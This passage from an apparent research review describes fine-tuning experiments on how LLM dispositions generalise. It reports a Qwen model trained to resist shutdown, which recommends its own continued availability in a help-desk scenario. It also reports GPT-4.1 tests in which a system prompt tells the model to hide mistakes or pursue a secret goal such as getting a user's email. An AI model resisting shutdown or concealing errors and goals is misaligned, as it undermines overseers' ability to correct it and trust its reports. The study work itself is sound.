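| The assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The assistant puts full effort into every question | 44.5% |
| This is one question from a larger set | 62.5% |

The sentence about boxing gives a rule rather than a reason. It probably works because the model learns to write the sentence and then acts on it. If $s$ stands for the sentence, the chance of a box is

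$$p(\text{box}) = p(s)\,p(\text{box} \mid s) + \big(1 - p(s)\big)\,p(\text{box} \mid \text{no } s)$$

Suppose the trained model writes the sentence in 95% of its answers. If it boxes 98% of those and 10% of the rest, the total is 94%. Training only needs to raise $p(s)$, because a model that has just said it will box its answer is already likely to do so. Two other results fit this account. Inserting the sentence at the start of a model's answer made boxes more likely, and transfer was just as strong, at 97.4%, when the training loss excluded the boxed answers.

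It is harder to explain why the neutral sentences helped, and De la Fuente and Conmy don't claim to know. Perhaps a fixed opening makes any answer resemble the training examples, which all ended in a box. A developer who had compared the rule only with using no sentence would have credited the rule's meaning with the whole improvement, even though another sentence achieved more than half of it.

Their experiment on concern for animals comes closer to *Teaching Claude Why*, because removing the moral reasons weakened the trait. It also has the control that the Claude study lacks. The training answers gave the same practical advice with and without the reasons, so better advice can't explain why the models trained with reasons showed more concern elsewhere. Those models still gave ordinary answers about programming. But the test scored how much concern a response expressed, and the training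 answers with reasons expressed more of it. The models may therefore have learned to state the reasons without learning to weigh them in a decision.

In a parallel experiment, training Qwen3.5-4B on answers that argued for the assistant's continued operation led it to resist being shut down in new scenarios. In one, it was working as a university help desk during a change of systems, and when a user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, it kept recommending that it stay available. The comparison is weaker here because the answers without the assistant's personal stake also argued for keeping the system running. Even so, the result suggests that training on reasons can spread a bad disposition as well as a good one.

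A disposition should also survive later training, but Qwen3-32B mostly lost what it had learned about impermanence when replay was added afterwards. De la Fuente and Conmy found that it kept more if it had trained on synthetic documents first. A version trained only on Claude Opus's answers lost up to 88% of its improvement in conduct during replay, while one that started with the documents lost at most 39%. Each figure comes from one run, but the contrast agrees with Anthropic's experience that documents add something chat examples don't. Anthropic found that its improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test than training on unrelated text.

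### Confessing to errors

A 2026 study by Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned to admit mistakes better from examples of mistakes it doesn't really make than from its own. Training text close to a model's own writing is therefore not always better. The study built on a method from *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which used 770 examples to teach models to report on themselves. The assistant answers a factual question, wrongly in half the examples. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant responds honestly. Models trained this way also admitted to hidden goals that a system prompt had given them, a situation unlike anything in the training data.

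Chaurasia and colleagues compared two sources for the wrong answers while keeping the questions and wording the same. They sampled GPT-4.1 ten times on each question and used those it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. One training set used wrong answers from these samples. The other used foreign errors, which are wrong answers the model never gave. (*Spilling the Beans* describes its errors as on-policy, but Chaurasia and colleagues classify the original recipe as off-policy, so the label alone is a poor guide to what either study did.)

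Training the model to confess to foreign errors transferred much further. In one test, a system prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake in it. After training on foreign errors, the rate at which the model admitted wrong answers was 48 points higher than the rate at which it disowned correct ones. The difference was 5 points after training on its own errors, about the same as with no training. In another test, the model worked as a tutor with a secret goal, such as obtaining the user's email address. After training on foreign errors, it admitted the goal nearly every time someone asked directly, while the other versions admitted it much less often.

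Training on foreign errors also made the model far less reliable. On factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, it was wrong 48% of the time after training on foreign errors and 11% after training on its own errors. The study gives two baselines for the original model, "essentially 0%" in its introduction and 9% in its results. The difference may come from how the researchers chose the questions, since the model made no errors on the attempt used to select them but could make some when it answered again. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the 37-point gap between the two kinds of training.

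The average push explains most of that gap. Suppose GPT-4.1 gets a training question wrong 40% of the time. If half the targets are its own wrong answers, the push towards them is only 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, compared with close to +0.5 if half are a wrong answer it never gives. The resulting error rate of 48% is close to the share of wrong answers in the training data, so the model seems to have generalised the errors as readily as the confessions. Chaurasia and colleagues report that the method doesn't work without training on the wrong answers, so it is suitable for auditing a copy of a model but not for training one that people will use.

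It is less clear why the confessions transferred. The researchers wondered whether the model believed its own mistakes too strongly to learn from disowning them. They compared mistakes it made in about 13% of samples with mistakes it made in 65%, but transfer was equally poor with both. Both versions also rejected foreign errors, which the model would never have made itself, 89% of the time, so the model had not merely learned to reject whatever it would have said. Their remaining suggestion is that honesty transfers when the confession agrees with what the model's behaviour implies it believes, as it does when the error is foreign.

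A simpler possibility is that errors from other sources have a stronger training effect and so change the model more, for better and worse. A developer could test this by training longer on the model's own errors until both versions had moved equally far from the original. The finding rests on one closed model and mostly on one training run per condition. It still counts against a general rule that data closer to the model's own writing are better, because the text that best preserved GPT-4.1's knowledge did the least to make it honest in new situations.
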